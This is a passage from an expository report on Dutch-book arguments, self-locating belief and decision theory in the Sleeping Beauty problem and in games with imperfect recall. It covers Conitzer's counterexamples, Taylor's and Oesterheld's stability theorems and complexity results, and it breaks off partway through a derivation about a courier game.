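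Bradley and Leitgeb offer a way to accept the proof without this consequence. They argue that betting odds can differ from credences. If so, the proof establishes the right odds but doesn't determine the credences. This doesn't help a causal halfer, because under causal decision theory she should bet according to her credences.

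## Conitzer's counterexamples (2015)

Briggs proved that evidential double-halfers are safe from Dutch books when Beauty has the same information at every awakening. Conitzer removed that condition and found a Dutch book that works against evidential reasoners whether they are halfers or thirders. It also assumes that a choice can be evidence of what the agent does in situations she can tell apart from her present one, as long as the differences don't matter to her.

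### White, black and grey rooms

The researchers wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and by Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. Only the colour of her room varies, and two fair coins decide it. Coin 1 lands on white or black, which sets the colour of Monday's room. Coin 2 lands on grey or "opposite". Grey makes Tuesday's room grey, while opposite makes it black if Monday's was white and white if Monday's was black. The four possible sequences are equally likely.

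| Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Monday's room | Tuesday's room |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | white | grey |
| White | Opposite | white | black |
| Black | Opposite | black | white |
| Black | Grey | black | grey |

If Beauty wakes in a white room, she can rule out only the last of these worlds. Each of the other three contains exactly one white room, so thirders and double-halfers give each a credence of 1/3. Lewisian halfers agree, because every world contains two awakenings. Coin 2 lands on opposite in two of the three worlds, so her credence in opposite is 2/3. By symmetry, it is also 2/3 in a black room.

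Before the experiment, the bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if coin 2 lands on grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if coin 2 lands on opposite. He offers nothing in a grey room. The table gives her net result if she buys every ticket.

| | Coin 2 lands on grey | Coin 2 lands on opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
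| Monday | −24 | +9 |
| Tuesday | no offer | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The first ticket pays 21 on average and costs 20, so any agent who wants money buys it. In a white room, a causal reasoner expects the second ticket to pay 2/3 × 33, or 22, so she refuses to buy it for 24.

An evidential reasoner takes her choice in the white room as strong evidence of her choice in a black one, since the two situations are perfectly symmetric. If coin 2 landed on opposite, she therefore expects to buy two tickets and gain 18. If it landed on grey, she buys one and loses 24. The value of buying is

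2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

and she accepts. She does the same in a black room, and finishes 2 poorer whatever the coins do. Since halfers and thirders have the same credences here, Conitzer blames evidential decision theory for the loss.

### Why the ticket looks good in both rooms

Before the experiment, planning to buy the second ticket at every opportunity has an expected value of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. But during the experiment, Beauty values this plan at 4 whether she sees white or black.

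Conitzer attributes this to a biased selection of cases. Beauty is in a black room at some point in three of the worlds. Accepting there makes money in two of them and loses money only in the one where a grey room follows. But when she is in a white room, she has ruled out the losing world, so she credits her decision with the gains from accepting in black rooms and leaves out the losses. The causal reasoner avoids the bias because she ignores black rooms when she is in a white one.

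The same error appears if one adds up the plan's value by colour. The worlds that contain a white room contribute ½ × 18 − ¼ × 24, or 3, to its value before the experiment, and so do the worlds that contain a black room. Together they seem to make the plan worth 6. But the two worlds in which coin 2 lands on opposite contain a room of each colour, so the sum includes their contribution of 9 twice. Removing the duplicate leaves −3. (This way of adding up the values is original.)

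Briggs's reasoning fails when Beauty's present choice is evidence about the bets she makes with different information. Let c be the amount she expects to collect from those bets. If her present choice is not evidence about them, c is the same whether she accepts or refuses, so it cancels out of the comparison and leaves the test that Briggs showed to be safe. Otherwise, c changes with her choice and does not cancel.

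Conitzer also describes how a causal thirder might explain the problem. On this view, an evidential reasoner mistakenly counts an act's effects once for every position like her own, and a halfer mistakenly fails to give extra weight to worlds with several positions she can't distinguish from her own. The two mistakes cancel exactly when the positions like hers are the same as those she can't distinguish from it. White and black rooms are alike but distinguishable, so only the first mistake occurs.

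Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* gives a simpler example that needs no bet in advance. A three-sided coin lands on heads, tails or its edge with equal probability. On heads Beauty wakes once and sees one signal, on tails she wakes once and sees another, and on edge she wakes twice and sees each signal once. Whenever she wakes, she presses Left or Right. Left pays 3 on heads or tails and nothing on edge. Right pays 2 at each awakening on edge and nothing otherwise. Always pressing Left earns 2 on average, and always pressing Right earns 4/3.

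When Beauty sees the first signal, she has credence 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in edge. If she reasons causally, she values Left at 1.5 and Right at 1, so she presses Left. If she reasons evidentially, she expects to press the same button after the other signal, so she values Right at 1/2 × 4 = 2 and presses it both times. This is the worse plan, although it doesn't guarantee a loss.

### Separating the two rooms

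An evidential reasoner could avoid the Dutch book by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. The second ticket would then be worth −2 to her, as it is to a causal reasoner.

Conitzer accepts that some additions to the story would justify this. For example, a neurological examination might have shown Beauty that one part of her brain makes decisions in white rooms and a completely separate part makes them in black rooms. But the Dutch book only has to work in some version of the case, and the examination might instead have shown that the colour of the room doesn't affect her decisions. Conitzer also doesn't think the link needs special support. If we see Kim being kind to somebody on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we have a reason to think the side matters.

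The link doesn't have to be perfect either. Let d be the amount by which accepting in one room raises Beauty's probability of accepting in the other. The ticket is then worth 6d − 2 to her, so she buys it whenever d is above 1/3. (The threshold is an original calculation, though Conitzer notes that the book survives if she is only 99 per cent confident that she chooses alike.)

This reply also looks weak because, under evidential decision theory, an agent must take account of whatever her act indicates. She can't ignore a correlation just because heeding it would cost her money, unless she adopts a different theory. An agent whose choices really are unconnected across colours is safe, but only because of how her mind happens to work.

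A halfer might instead try to change her credences by using the self-sampling assumption with a reference class that includes awakenings in white and black rooms but not in grey ones. In a white room, the white-then-grey world keeps its full weight of 1/4. The two worlds with a room of each colour get 1/8 each, because only one of their two class members sees white. Her credence in opposite falls to 1/2, and she values the ticket at −3, as she did before the experiment. (These figures are original.) Conitzer considers this response and objects that only the bets distinguish white and black rooms from grey ones. It would be strange if what Beauty should believe about a coin depended on where bets are offered.

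### Are the bets fair?

The bookmaker's offers use only information that Beauty also has. He needs only to see the colour of the room, so he can sleep and forget as she does, like the bookmaker in Hitchcock's scheme. Beauty loses even if he tells her his whole strategy in advance, so that she knows exactly how she will lose.

Foresight doesn't help her on the first bet. If she expects to buy the later tickets, refusing the first one leaves her with an average loss of 3 instead of a certain loss of 2. A way to prevent herself from buying the later tickets would help, and before the experiment she would pay up to 3 for it.

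Schwarz's defence of causal halfers does not seem to help Beauty here. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, he argues that a Dutch book counts against an agent only if it reveals an inconsistency in how she values things. Beauty seems to have such an inconsistency. She now values the plan at −3, but she knows that on Monday she will value it at 4, because Monday's room is always white or black.

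The problem also arises without forgetting. Conitzer describes a version with two Beauties, White and Black, who are psychological twins with a joint bank account. With probability 1/4 only White wakes, with probability 1/4 only Black wakes, and with probability 1/2 both wake in separate rooms on the same day. They can't communicate. When White wakes, her credence that Black is also awake is 2/3, and she assumes that Black will choose as she does. The same calculation gives 4, so both accept, and their account loses 2 for certain.

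Conitzer is more cautious about this version because several rational agents can do badly together, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the players in that dilemma, however, White and Black want exactly the same thing. Another possible objection is that a single bookmaker knows more than either Beauty. Two bookmakers with a joint account, each sleeping and waking with one of the twins, would remove that advantage.

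In the twins example, it is hard to blame the rules for self-locating belief, because White knows who she is and what day it is, and is unsure only whether somebody else is awake. The loss comes from combining her private information with the assumption that her twin, who has different information, will act as she does.

Conitzer considers this a serious blow to evidential decision theory, though the Dutch book doesn't seem to apply when an act is evidence about a brain lesion or a predictor's decision. An evidential theorist might restrict the theory to those cases, but Conitzer doubts whether this restriction can be made coherent. The result also limits the usual defence of evidential halfers. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* still relies on the evidential reply to Hitchcock, which works for his bets because all the awakenings look the same.

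### The two coins and the Halfer Rule

Conitzer gives a separate example against the Halfer Rule itself. Researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both days. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell the coins apart. Conitzer asks how confident she should be, when she sees heads, that the two coins landed the same way.

The answer seems to be 1/2, since the result of one fair coin is no evidence about whether another matches it. But under the Halfer Rule, seeing heads eliminates only the world with two tails. The other three worlds get 1/3 each, and the coins match in just one of them, so Beauty's credence in a match is 1/3, as it also is if she sees tails. Because Beauty sees heads twice in the world with two heads, a thirder gives that world double weight and gets the expected answer of 1/2.

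This conflicts with the Reflection Principle, which says that someone who is certain of having a particular credence tomorrow should have it today. The principle is one of the main reasons for being a halfer, since the thirder's predictable drop from 1/2 to 1/3 seems to violate it. Thirders can reply that one shouldn't consider Monday apart from Tuesday, when Beauty may not wake. Halfers can't give this reply in the two-coin example, because Beauty always wakes on both days and her credence in a match is always 1/3.

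Conitzer then lets the researchers tell her the day a few minutes after they show her the coin. If she has seen heads, then whether she learns that it is Monday or Tuesday, only two worlds remain and her credence in a match returns to 1/2. So her credence is 1/3, although she knows it will be 1/2 in a few minutes whichever day they name, and she won't sleep or forget anything in between. *A challenge for halfers* makes a similar objection about a Beauty who hasn't yet opened her eyes. Her credence in heads is 1/2, although she knows that whatever she sees will justify lowering it.

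One can turn the example into a Dutch book against an evidential double-halfer who links her choices across heads and tails. At each awakening, the bookmaker offers a bet that wins $1 if the coins differ and loses $1.50 if they match. She expects to accept twice in every world, so she values accepting at 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3, or about $0.33. If she has also accepted an even bet of $2.50 on Sunday that the coins match, she loses 50 cents either way. A causal double-halfer accepts the same bets. Thirders refuse the waking bet under either theory, provided that the evidential thirder links her choices in the same way. (These bets are original.)

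Halfers who give up the Halfer Rule still face a problem. Conitzer considers a version in which the researchers wake Beauty only on days whose coin landed heads. On waking, any plausible halfer gives 1/3 to each of the three remaining worlds, since the only reason to favour the world with two heads is that it contains more awakenings. A halfer who wants to say 1/2 in the first version must therefore let her credence on seeing heads depend on whether the researchers would have woken her if that day's coin had landed tails. Lewis's rule, which treats her present awakening as a random draw from her actual ones, has this feature.

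John Pittard prefers credences of this kind and accepts the odd consequence that two people can share all their information and still rationally disagree. Suppose the researchers run the original Sleeping Beauty experiment and also wake a man called Alex on one of the two days, chosen at random. Beauty and Alex wake together and talk. Alex was certain to find her awake on tails but had only an even chance of it on heads, so his credence in heads is 1/3. Beauty had an even chance of finding him awake at any given awakening, so under the random-draw rule her credence stays at 1/2. Someone could buy a ticket that pays out on heads from Alex and sell it to Beauty at a higher price, a money pump that Conitzer regards as trivial to set up. The Halfer Rule avoids the disagreement by lowering Beauty's credence to 1/3 as well.

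Halfers who keep the Halfer Rule can say that extra information changes the problem. Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2023), in *Too clever by halving*, try to rebut this response. In one of their cases, two independent coins are tossed, and each coin that lands heads has its number displayed on one of the two days, chosen at random. If Beauty sees no number, the Halfer Rule gives her a credence of 3/7 that coin 1 landed heads. If she sees only the number 2, it gives her 1/3. Both results come from the same experiment, and the coins are independent, so it is much harder to attribute the difference to a change of problem.

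Their other argument changes the original case only slightly. If the coin lands heads, a second toss decides whether Beauty's single awakening is on Monday or Tuesday. A halfer who doesn't know the day still has credence 1/2 in heads. If she learns it is Monday, she can rule out the heads world with a Tuesday awakening, and her credence falls to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she learns it is Tuesday. Button and his co-authors argue that if her credence would be 1/3 whichever day she learns it is, it should be 1/3 when she doesn't know.

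The dispute about double-halfing has continued over a related case in which the researchers toss a coin on each day. Ackermans argues in *A double-halfer embarrassment* (2025) that double-halfers must let the coin's known fairness settle their credence about Monday's toss but not about today's toss, a distinction that thirders don't need.

### Games that causal thirders play badly

The rooms and the three-sided coin favour causal thirders, but their pairing fails in other games. One is James Shaw's Waking Game. If a fair coin lands heads, Beauty wakes once, and gets $400 for pressing Left or $200 for pressing Right. If it lands tails, she wakes on four days without remembering the earlier ones. She gets $200 if she presses Right every day, or if she presses Left on Monday and Right at least once later, and $100 otherwise.

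Shaw rules out randomising and supposes that Beauty has watched enough earlier runs to be convinced that people press the same button every time. A thirder has credence 1/5 that the coin landed heads, 1/5 that it landed tails and today is Monday, and 3/5 that it landed tails and today is a later day. The table gives a causal thirder's expected payoffs.

| What she presses at any other awakening | Left now | Right now |
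|---|---|---|
| Left | $160 | $180 |
| Right | $180 | $200 |

She does better with Right in both rows, so she always presses it and gets $200. Always pressing Left would have given her $250 on average.

On tails, changing from Left to Right on any one of the last three days can raise the payoff from $100 to $200. The causal thirder's mistake is to give each of those days full credit for the increase, although she can collect it only once. Because of her thirder beliefs, she then gives the increase three times the weight it deserves. A causal halfer gives less weight to tails and presses Left. An evidential halfer also presses Left, which she values at $250, compared with $200 for Right. An evidential thirder presses Right.

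The Waking Game therefore seems to support halfing. But Shaw (2013), in *De se belief and rational choice*, argues that standard decision theory fails in some cases of this kind, and that the rational choice in those cases doesn't depend on the agent's credences about where in the story she is. If so, we can't use her choices to determine what those credences should be.

Conitzer raises the same doubt with a game called Three Awakenings, which has no coin toss for halfers and thirders to disagree about. Beauty wakes on three days, each time with no memory of earlier awakenings, and presses Left or Right. Her payoff depends only on how many times she presses Right.

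| Presses of Right | Payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Suppose again that she is sure her other two presses match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her payoff from $200 to $300. If both are Right, pressing Right now raises it from $0 to $100. Right is $100 better in either case, so a causal reasoner always presses Right and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have earned her $200. An evidential reasoner compares $200 with $100 and presses Left.

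A causal reasoner can even earn more by having a false belief. In another version, a biased coin has a 99 per cent chance of landing heads. If it does, Beauty plays Three Awakenings. On tails she also wakes three times, but simply gets $100 for each press of Left. She wakes equally often either way, so everyone agrees that her credence in heads should be 99 per cent. With that credence, a causal reasoner always presses Right, which is worth $99 on average. If her credence in heads were 1 per cent, she would always press Left, which is worth $201 on average. Nobody would conclude from the higher payoff that the coin probably landed tails, so the payoffs from choices like these are poor evidence about which credences are correct.

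The assumption that the other presses match does a good deal of the work. If Beauty can toss a separate coin at each awakening, the best plan is to press Right with probability of about 0.15, which is worth about $221. As with the absent-minded driver, a causal reasoner who expects to follow this plan elsewhere has no reason to depart from it now. But she also has no reason to depart from always pressing Right if she expects to do that elsewhere, so causal decision theory doesn't exclude the poor result. (This calculation is original.)

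### Additive games

In Three Awakenings, the value of one press depends on the others, and Beauty's selves can't coordinate because they don't remember each other. Conitzer defines a class of additive games to see what happens without this dependence. In these games, chance alone determines how many times Beauty wakes and what she knows each time, and each act changes her total payoff by an amount that doesn't depend on her other acts.

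The proposition is that a causal thirder always maximises her expected total payoff in an additive game, as judged before it begins, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. To see why, let v be an awakening, P(v) the prior probability of the chance outcome in which it occurs, and g(v, a) the amount that act a contributes there. Beauty can't tell apart the awakenings in an information set I, so her plan gives the same act for all of them. The contribution of I to the value of her plan is

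the sum over all awakenings v in I of P(v) × g(v, a)

The value of the plan is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. The contributions are independent, so the best plan chooses the best act for each information set separately.

When a causal thirder wakes in I, her credence in each awakening v is P(v) divided by a constant that is the same for every awakening in I. She chooses the act with the highest sum of credence times g(v, a) over those awakenings. The constant doesn't affect which act has the highest sum, so she chooses the act in the best plan. A halfer divides each world's probability among its awakenings in I, and so gives too little weight to awakenings in worlds that contain many of them.

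Conitzer's example of a halfer who chooses wrongly uses the original Sleeping Beauty experiment. Left pays 3 at a heads awakening, and Right pays 2 at each tails awakening. A causal halfer values Left at 1.5 and Right at 1, so she presses Left. But always pressing Right is worth 2 on average, while always pressing Left is worth only 1.5. If Left instead pays 5 on heads, always pressing Left is the better plan, worth 2.5 on average. An evidential thirder then makes the opposite error and presses Right, because her double counting leads her to value Left at 5/3 and Right at 8/3.

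The bets in the white, black and grey rooms form an additive game, and so does the three-sided coin. By the proposition, causal thirders are therefore safe in both, even though Beauty's information varies. The Waking Game and Three Awakenings are not additive, and in both the evidential double-halfer chooses the better of the two fixed plans. Each of Briggs's safe pairings thus has an advantage in some games that the proof doesn't cover.

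Conitzer allows that the proposition might extend a little further, but the coordination problem could return if Beauty's acts affect what she later knows. An act might then be valuable mainly because it helps her choose well later, and these indirect benefits need not be additive even if the direct payoffs are.

Outside additive games, a causal thirder can also face a certain loss. If $200 is subtracted from every payoff in Three Awakenings, she breaks even by always pressing Left. But on the same assumption about her other presses, she presses Right three times and loses $100. (This variation is original to this report.) These presses aren't bets in Briggs's sense, because the payoff from each depends on the others. In *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, Korzukhin (2020) claims to construct a Dutch book against causal thirders in a generalised Sleeping Beauty case. If both results are right,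 that case can't be an additive game whose rules Beauty knows from the start. Korzukhin combines his Dutch book with those of Briggs and Hitchcock to argue for halfing and against causal decision theory, which he faults for letting outcomes the agent knows are impossible influence her choice.

Conitzer's later work also counts against treating causal decision theory as the safe option. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a single decision in which a causal reasoner accepts an expected loss, and they extend it to a Dutch book with decisions at different times.

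Even within additive games, the proposition doesn't prove that thirders have the right beliefs. Conitzer points out that a halfer may deny that Beauty, once awake, should still care about the plan that looked best on Sunday. One could avoid this objection by supposing that Beauty cares only about the next few minutes and gets a piece of chocolate immediately after each choice, so that her choices reflect her beliefs about her present situation, whatever she does on other days. But halfers and thirders would still disagree about which button she should press, because they disagree about how likely each button is to bring her chocolate now.

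## General results for games with imperfect recall (2016 to 2026)

Conitzer's additive games exclude any problem in which one act changes the value of another or determines whether the agent chooses again. The absent-minded driver's acts do both. Theorems published since 2016 cover such problems too. They start from the ex ante optimal policy, without a bookmaker, and address whether an agent who has adopted that policy still wants to follow it once the situation has begun.

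### Taylor's theorem

Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, models an environment as a set of states. In each state the agent receives an observation, which may be the same in several states, and chooses an act based only on that observation. The state and the act determine the probabilities of the next state, and the process continues until it reaches a final state with a payoff. A policy gives the probability of each act for each observation. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent works out the ex ante optimal policy and follows it.

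Taylor proves that a causal thirder who expects to follow the ex ante optimal policy everywhere else has no reason to depart from it now. A policy that meets this condition is "stable" for the causal thirder, and the term applies in the same way to the other pairings of decision theory and self-locating beliefs.

To see why the theorem holds, let F(s) be the average number of times the agent passes through state s under the policy. Let Q(s, a) be her expected payoff if she does a in s this once and follows the policy afterwards. Now suppose that whenever she receives observation o, she does a slightly more often and b slightly less often, by a small probability ε. Her expected payoff changes by about

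ε × the sum over all states s with observation o of F(s) × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

This estimate ignores runs in which the adjustment changes two of her acts, but their probability is of order ε², so they don't matter if ε is small enough. A thirder's credence in s is F(s) divided by a total that is the same for every state with that observation. The sum is therefore positive exactly when a causal thirder prefers a to b. If she preferred a and the policy sometimes prescribed b, the adjustment would raise her expected payoff, so the policy would not be optimal.

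The driver's calculations fit this pattern. In the bar, his payoff rises with p at a rate of 4 − 6p. At an exit, the causal thirder's rate is (4 − 6p) ÷ (1 + p), where 1 + p is the average number of exits he reaches.

As a reader pointed out under Taylor's post, this is essentially Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 result for game trees. Taylor restated it in terms of CDT and SIA, and also applied it to problems with predictors by treating a predictor's simulation as another copy of the agent.

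Demski (2019), in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, discusses a case of this kind in which a predictor runs a perfect simulation of an agent facing two transparent boxes, a small one containing $100 and a large one containing $1,000. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the real agent meets the same two full boxes. Otherwise the real agent finds the large box empty. An agent who sees two full boxes and is sure this is not the simulation gains $100 by taking both.

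In Taylor's model, however, the agent can't rule out being the simulation. Suppose she cares about what the real agent gets, and expects to take only the large box whenever she sees both full. As a thirder, she is equally confident that she is the simulation and that she is real. Taking one box leads to $1,000 either way. Taking both leads to $100 if she is the simulation and $1,100 if she is real, or $600 on average. She therefore takes one box, although she is a causal reasoner. (The averages are original calculations.)

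### Oesterheld's evidential counterpart

Caspar Oesterheld showed in a comment on Taylor's post that the optimal policy is also stable for an evidential double-halfer. He credited Briggs and Schwarz with the same point about single decisions and extended it to agents who face several different decisions.

Suppose the agent receives observation o. As a double-halfer, she considers every complete course of events in which o occurs and divides its prior probability by the probability that o occurs at all. As an evidential reasoner, she assumes that if she does a now, she does it whenever she receives o. The value of a is therefore

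[the sum over courses of events H containing o of P(H, if she does a at every o) × payoff of H] ÷ P(o occurs)

The divisor is the same for every act, because her response to o can make a difference only after she has received o. Courses of events without o also don't depend on a. So she ranks acts exactly as she would have ranked them beforehand if she had been choosing her response to o with the rest of her policy fixed.

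An evidential thirder multiplies each payoff by the number of times o occurs, adds the results, and divides by the average number of occurrences. Both numbers can depend on her act, so her ranking can differ from the one she would have made beforehand.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, noticed that Oesterheld's calculation includes a redundant step, in which the double-halfer divides the probability of each course of events among her possible positions in it and then adds the shares back together. Oesterheld agreed that the step was mathematically unnecessary, and said he had included it only because evidential decision theorists are normally supposed to have self-locating beliefs. An evidential double-halfer can therefore choose well without working out how likely she is to be in each position.

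Demski at first summed up the two results as "CDT+SIA = EDT+SSA = UDT1.0", where SSA has the minimal reference class. UDT1.0 is the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a response to one observation at a time, while UDT1.1 chooses a whole policy at once. Wei Dai objected that the three differ in how well they coordinate the agent's choices. A causal thirder can't even coordinate the choices she makes on the same observation. An evidential double-halfer can, but can't coordinate choices on different observations. UDT1.0 can probably coordinate some of those, but others seem to need UDT1.1. Demski accepted the correction and added it to the post.

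### Both belief rules on any game tree

Tewolde and colleagues define the two belief rules for any one-player game with imperfect recall. Such a game is a tree of decision points and chance events, and each complete path ends with a payoff. A strategy gives the probability of each act at each information set. For an agent following a given strategy, let visits(I) be the average number of times she enters information set I, and reach(I) the probability that she enters it at least once.

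Generalised thirding gives a credence to each decision point h in I:

Cr(h) = P(h) ÷ visits(I)

Generalised double-halfing gives a credence to each complete path z that passes through I:

Cr(z) = P(z) ÷ reach(I)

P(h) is the probability, judged before the game, that play reaches h, and P(z) is the probability, also judged before the game, that play follows z. Piccione and Rubinstein called these rules consistency and Z-consistency.

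The four pairings can disagree only in games with absentmindedness, where some path enters I more than once, as the tails path does in Sleeping Beauty. Otherwise visits(I) equals reach(I), and the agent has no other choice in I that her present act could be evidence about, so all four pairings lead to the same choice.

Oesterheld and Conitzer examined whether choices made from within such a game can be reasonable by ex ante standards. Tewolde and colleagues credit them with a result that connects the two safe pairings. Every ex ante optimal strategy is stable for an evidential double-halfer, and every strategy stable for an evidential double-halfer is stable for a causal thirder. The first part is Oesterheld's earlier observation. The second part holds because the causal thirder's calculation measures the effect of small changes to the agent's behaviour at I, and if no change there would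 have raised her ex ante payoff, then no small change would have.

An optimal strategy always exists in these games, so both safe pairings always have at least one stable strategy. The crossed pairings aren't guaranteed to keep to an optimal plan, as the original driver example showed. Neither is a halfer who uses SSA with a wider reference class, as Draper and Pust showed with their bets against Lewis's rule.

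### Stable strategies that do badly

Wei Dai used a version of the absent-minded driver problem with different payoffs to dispute the value of the causal thirder's stability. Exiting at the first exit is worth 1, exiting at the second is worth 0, and passing both is worth 2. The best plan is to continue every time.

A causal thirder who expects to exit every time has no reason to change his plan. He is certain he is at the first exit, where exiting gets him 1. If he continued, he would exit at the second and get 0. Wei Dai called this reasoning "obviously crazy". An evidential double-halfer continues, because always continuing is worth 2 and always exiting is worth 1.

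The causal thirder has a still worse stable plan. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff in the bar is

1 − p + 2p²

This is lowest at p = 1/4, where it is 7/8. At an exit, a driver who expects to follow that plan has credence 4/5 that he is at the first exit. Exiting is worth 4/5 × 1, or 0.8. Continuing is worth 4/5 × 1/2 + 1/5 × 2, which is also 0.8, so he has no reason to depart from the worst plan available. (The calculations for p = 1/4 are original.)

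Taylor had said that stability is necessary but not sufficient for optimality, and compared stable policies to equilibria in cooperative games, where each player does the best she can given what the others do but the group could still do better. Wei Dai's driver is in a similar position, with his choices at different exits corresponding to the choices of different players. His reasoning at one exit is correct if he would exit at the next, and the theory gives him no reason to expect otherwise.

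Evidential double-halfing doesn't avoid the difficulty entirely. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the agent chooses L, C or R at her first decision. L takes her to another decision that she can't tell apart from the first. R takes her to a second information set, where she chooses X or Y. She gets 5 for the path L, R, X, 1 for the path R, Y, and 0 for every other path.

If she tosses a fair coin to choose between L and R and then chooses X, a double-halfer at the first information set thinks it 1/2 likely that she is on the path that starts with R. A thirder puts this at 1/3, because each path that starts with L contains two decisions at that information set. The table gives the ex ante payoff of three strategies and shows whether each is stable under each safe pairing.

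| First information set | Second information set | Payoff | Causal thirder | Evidential double-halfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | X | 0 | stable | not stable |
| Always R | Y | 1 | stable | stable |
| L or R, each with probability 1/2 | X | 1.25 | stable | stable |

A causal thirder who always chooses C sees no benefit in departing once, since a single L or R never leads to the payoff of 5. An evidential double-halfer notices that if she tosses a coin between L and R, she does so at both decisions and gets L followed by R a quarter of the time. She has to consider coin tosses as well as fixed acts, because always choosing L and always choosing R are both worth nothing when she plans to choose X.

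She can't move from the middle row to the bottom one, because to gain the extra 0.25 she would have to change her behaviour at both information sets together, and she controls only one at a time. If she expects to choose Y at the second information set, always choosing R is the best she can do at the first. If she expects always to choose R at the first, she should choose Y at the second.

The same problem arises in a simpler game without absentmindedness. Suppose Beauty presses Left or Right on Monday and again on Tuesday. She knows what day it is, but on Tuesday she has forgotten what she pressed. She gets 1 for pressing Left both days, 2 for pressing Right both days, and nothing for a mismatch. No path enters an information set twice, so all four pairings give the same results, and pressing Left both days is stable under all of them.

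If every payoff is reduced by 2, Beauty loses 1 for certain by pressing Left both days, although pressing Right both days would cost her nothing. Briggs's proof doesn't cover these presses, any more than it covers Three Awakenings, but here even an evidential double-halfer can be stuck with a sure loss that she could have avoided. (Both versions of the game are original.)

### The landscape of strategies

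An agent's ex ante payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities that make up her strategy. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of the acts and chance events along it. The ex ante payoff is the sum, over all paths, of each path's probability times its payoff. If a path contains two decisions from the same information set, a probability can be squared, as in the driver's 4p − 3p². Tewolde and colleagues also show how to turn any polynomial into a game of this kind.

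One can picture the polynomial as a landscape in which each point is a strategy and its height is the payoff. An ex ante optimal strategy is the highest point. An evidential double-halfer is satisfied at any point where no change to the probabilities at a single information set, however large, would take her higher. A causal thirder is satisfied wherever the ground is level, or rises only towards strategies that are impossible because a probability would be below 0 or above 1. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the causal thirder's stable strategies are exactly these points, which are called Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points.

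Level ground can be a peak, a saddle or the bottom of a valley. The bottom is where Wei Dai's driver stands if he continues with probability 1/4. This picture also explains Conitzer's proposition about additive games, because in those games each act adds a separate amount to the total and the polynomial has no squares or products. The landscape is then a flat slope, and any point from which no small step leads upwards is also a highest point. (The connection to additive games is an original observation.)

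The table summarises how hard it is to find each kind of strategy in general.

| Strategy | Place in the landscape | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal | Highest point | NP-hard, and hard to approximate |
| Stable for an evidential double-halfer | Highest point reachable by changing any one information set | Hard to approximate in general |
| Stable for a causal thirder | Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point | CLS-complete in many games |

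A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also provide one for a large family of problems that computer scientists have failed to solve efficiently. An algorithm can efficiently find the best strategy for an agent with perfect recall. With imperfect recall, deciding whether any strategy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, even if the game has only one information set and no path contains more than three moves. With only one information set, an evidential double-halfer is satisfied only with a strategy that has the highest expected payoff, so finding a stable strategy for her is as hard as finding the best one.

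CLS (continuous local search) is a class of problems that one can solve by making small improvements until none is left. This can take impractically long in the worst case, and computer scientists doubt that a faster method always exists. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding a stable strategy for a causal thirder is as hard as any problem in CLS. They also show that this problem is itself in CLS if one can easily calculate a minimum for how often the agent visits any information set that she visits at all. The driver and the usual versions of Sleeping Beauty meet this condition. Without such a minimum, the causal thirder may have to divide by a tiny number of expected visits, which magnifies small errors.

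A causal thirder's strategies are easier to find because she accepts more of them, so these results don't make causal thirding the better guide to action. Deciding whether she has a stable strategy with at least a given payoff is again NP-hard. In games without absentmindedness, where the pairings agree, the evidential double-halfer's problem is also CLS-complete, under the same condition about visits.

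The causal thirder's calculation is still useful in practice because it gives the slope of the expected payoff, which a computer can use to improve the strategy in small steps (gradient ascent). Suppose that in the game with L, C and R, chance chooses between X and Y with equal probability. The agent should never choose C, and if she chooses R with probability r, her expected payoff is 3r − 2.5r². Gradient ascent ends at r = 0.6, which is the best strategy. (Tewolde and colleagues mistakenly swap the probabilities of L and R here.) But for Wei Dai's driver, gradient ascent from any p below 1/4 ends at always exiting.

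Some forms of forgetting cause less trouble. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) covers games in which every loss of memory can be traced to the player forgetting her own earlier act. In these games, a player's best strategy against given opponents can be found efficiently, and every time-consistent strategy is optimal from the start. Beauty's Monday and Tuesday presses are of this kind, yet she can keep choosing Left even though pressing Right on both days would be better. The optimality result must therefore depend on her being able to revise the rest of her plan along with her present act, so that on Monday she could switch both presses to Right.

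### Games with other players

*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the causal test to games with several players. It builds on Piccione and Rubinstein's multiselves approach, which treats an agent at each decision point as a separate self who controls only what she does there. A multiselves equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no self has a reason to change her act. The paper defines four versions, which from least to most demanding are "agent", "Nash", "sequential" and "perfect", and shows that every finite game has at least one of each.

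The stricter versions matter for situations the agent doesn't expect to reach. In Taylor's model, if a policy never leads to some observation, all the weights for that observation are zero, so the policy may prescribe anything there. Sequential and perfect equilibria in ordinary game theory were designed to require sensible choices at such points too.

Coordination among an agent's own selves helps her when she is the only player, but it can leave a game with other players without an equilibrium. Philipp Wichardt published an example of such a game in 2008. In a similar game, two copies of a courier each choose one of two doors without communicating. If they choose the same door, they get 5, or −1 if a guard is waiting there. If they choose different doors, they get nothing. The guard gains whatever the couriers lose.

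Let each copy choose the left door with probability p, and let the guard wait there with probability g. The couriers' payoff is

(5 − g)p² + (4 + g)(1 − p)²

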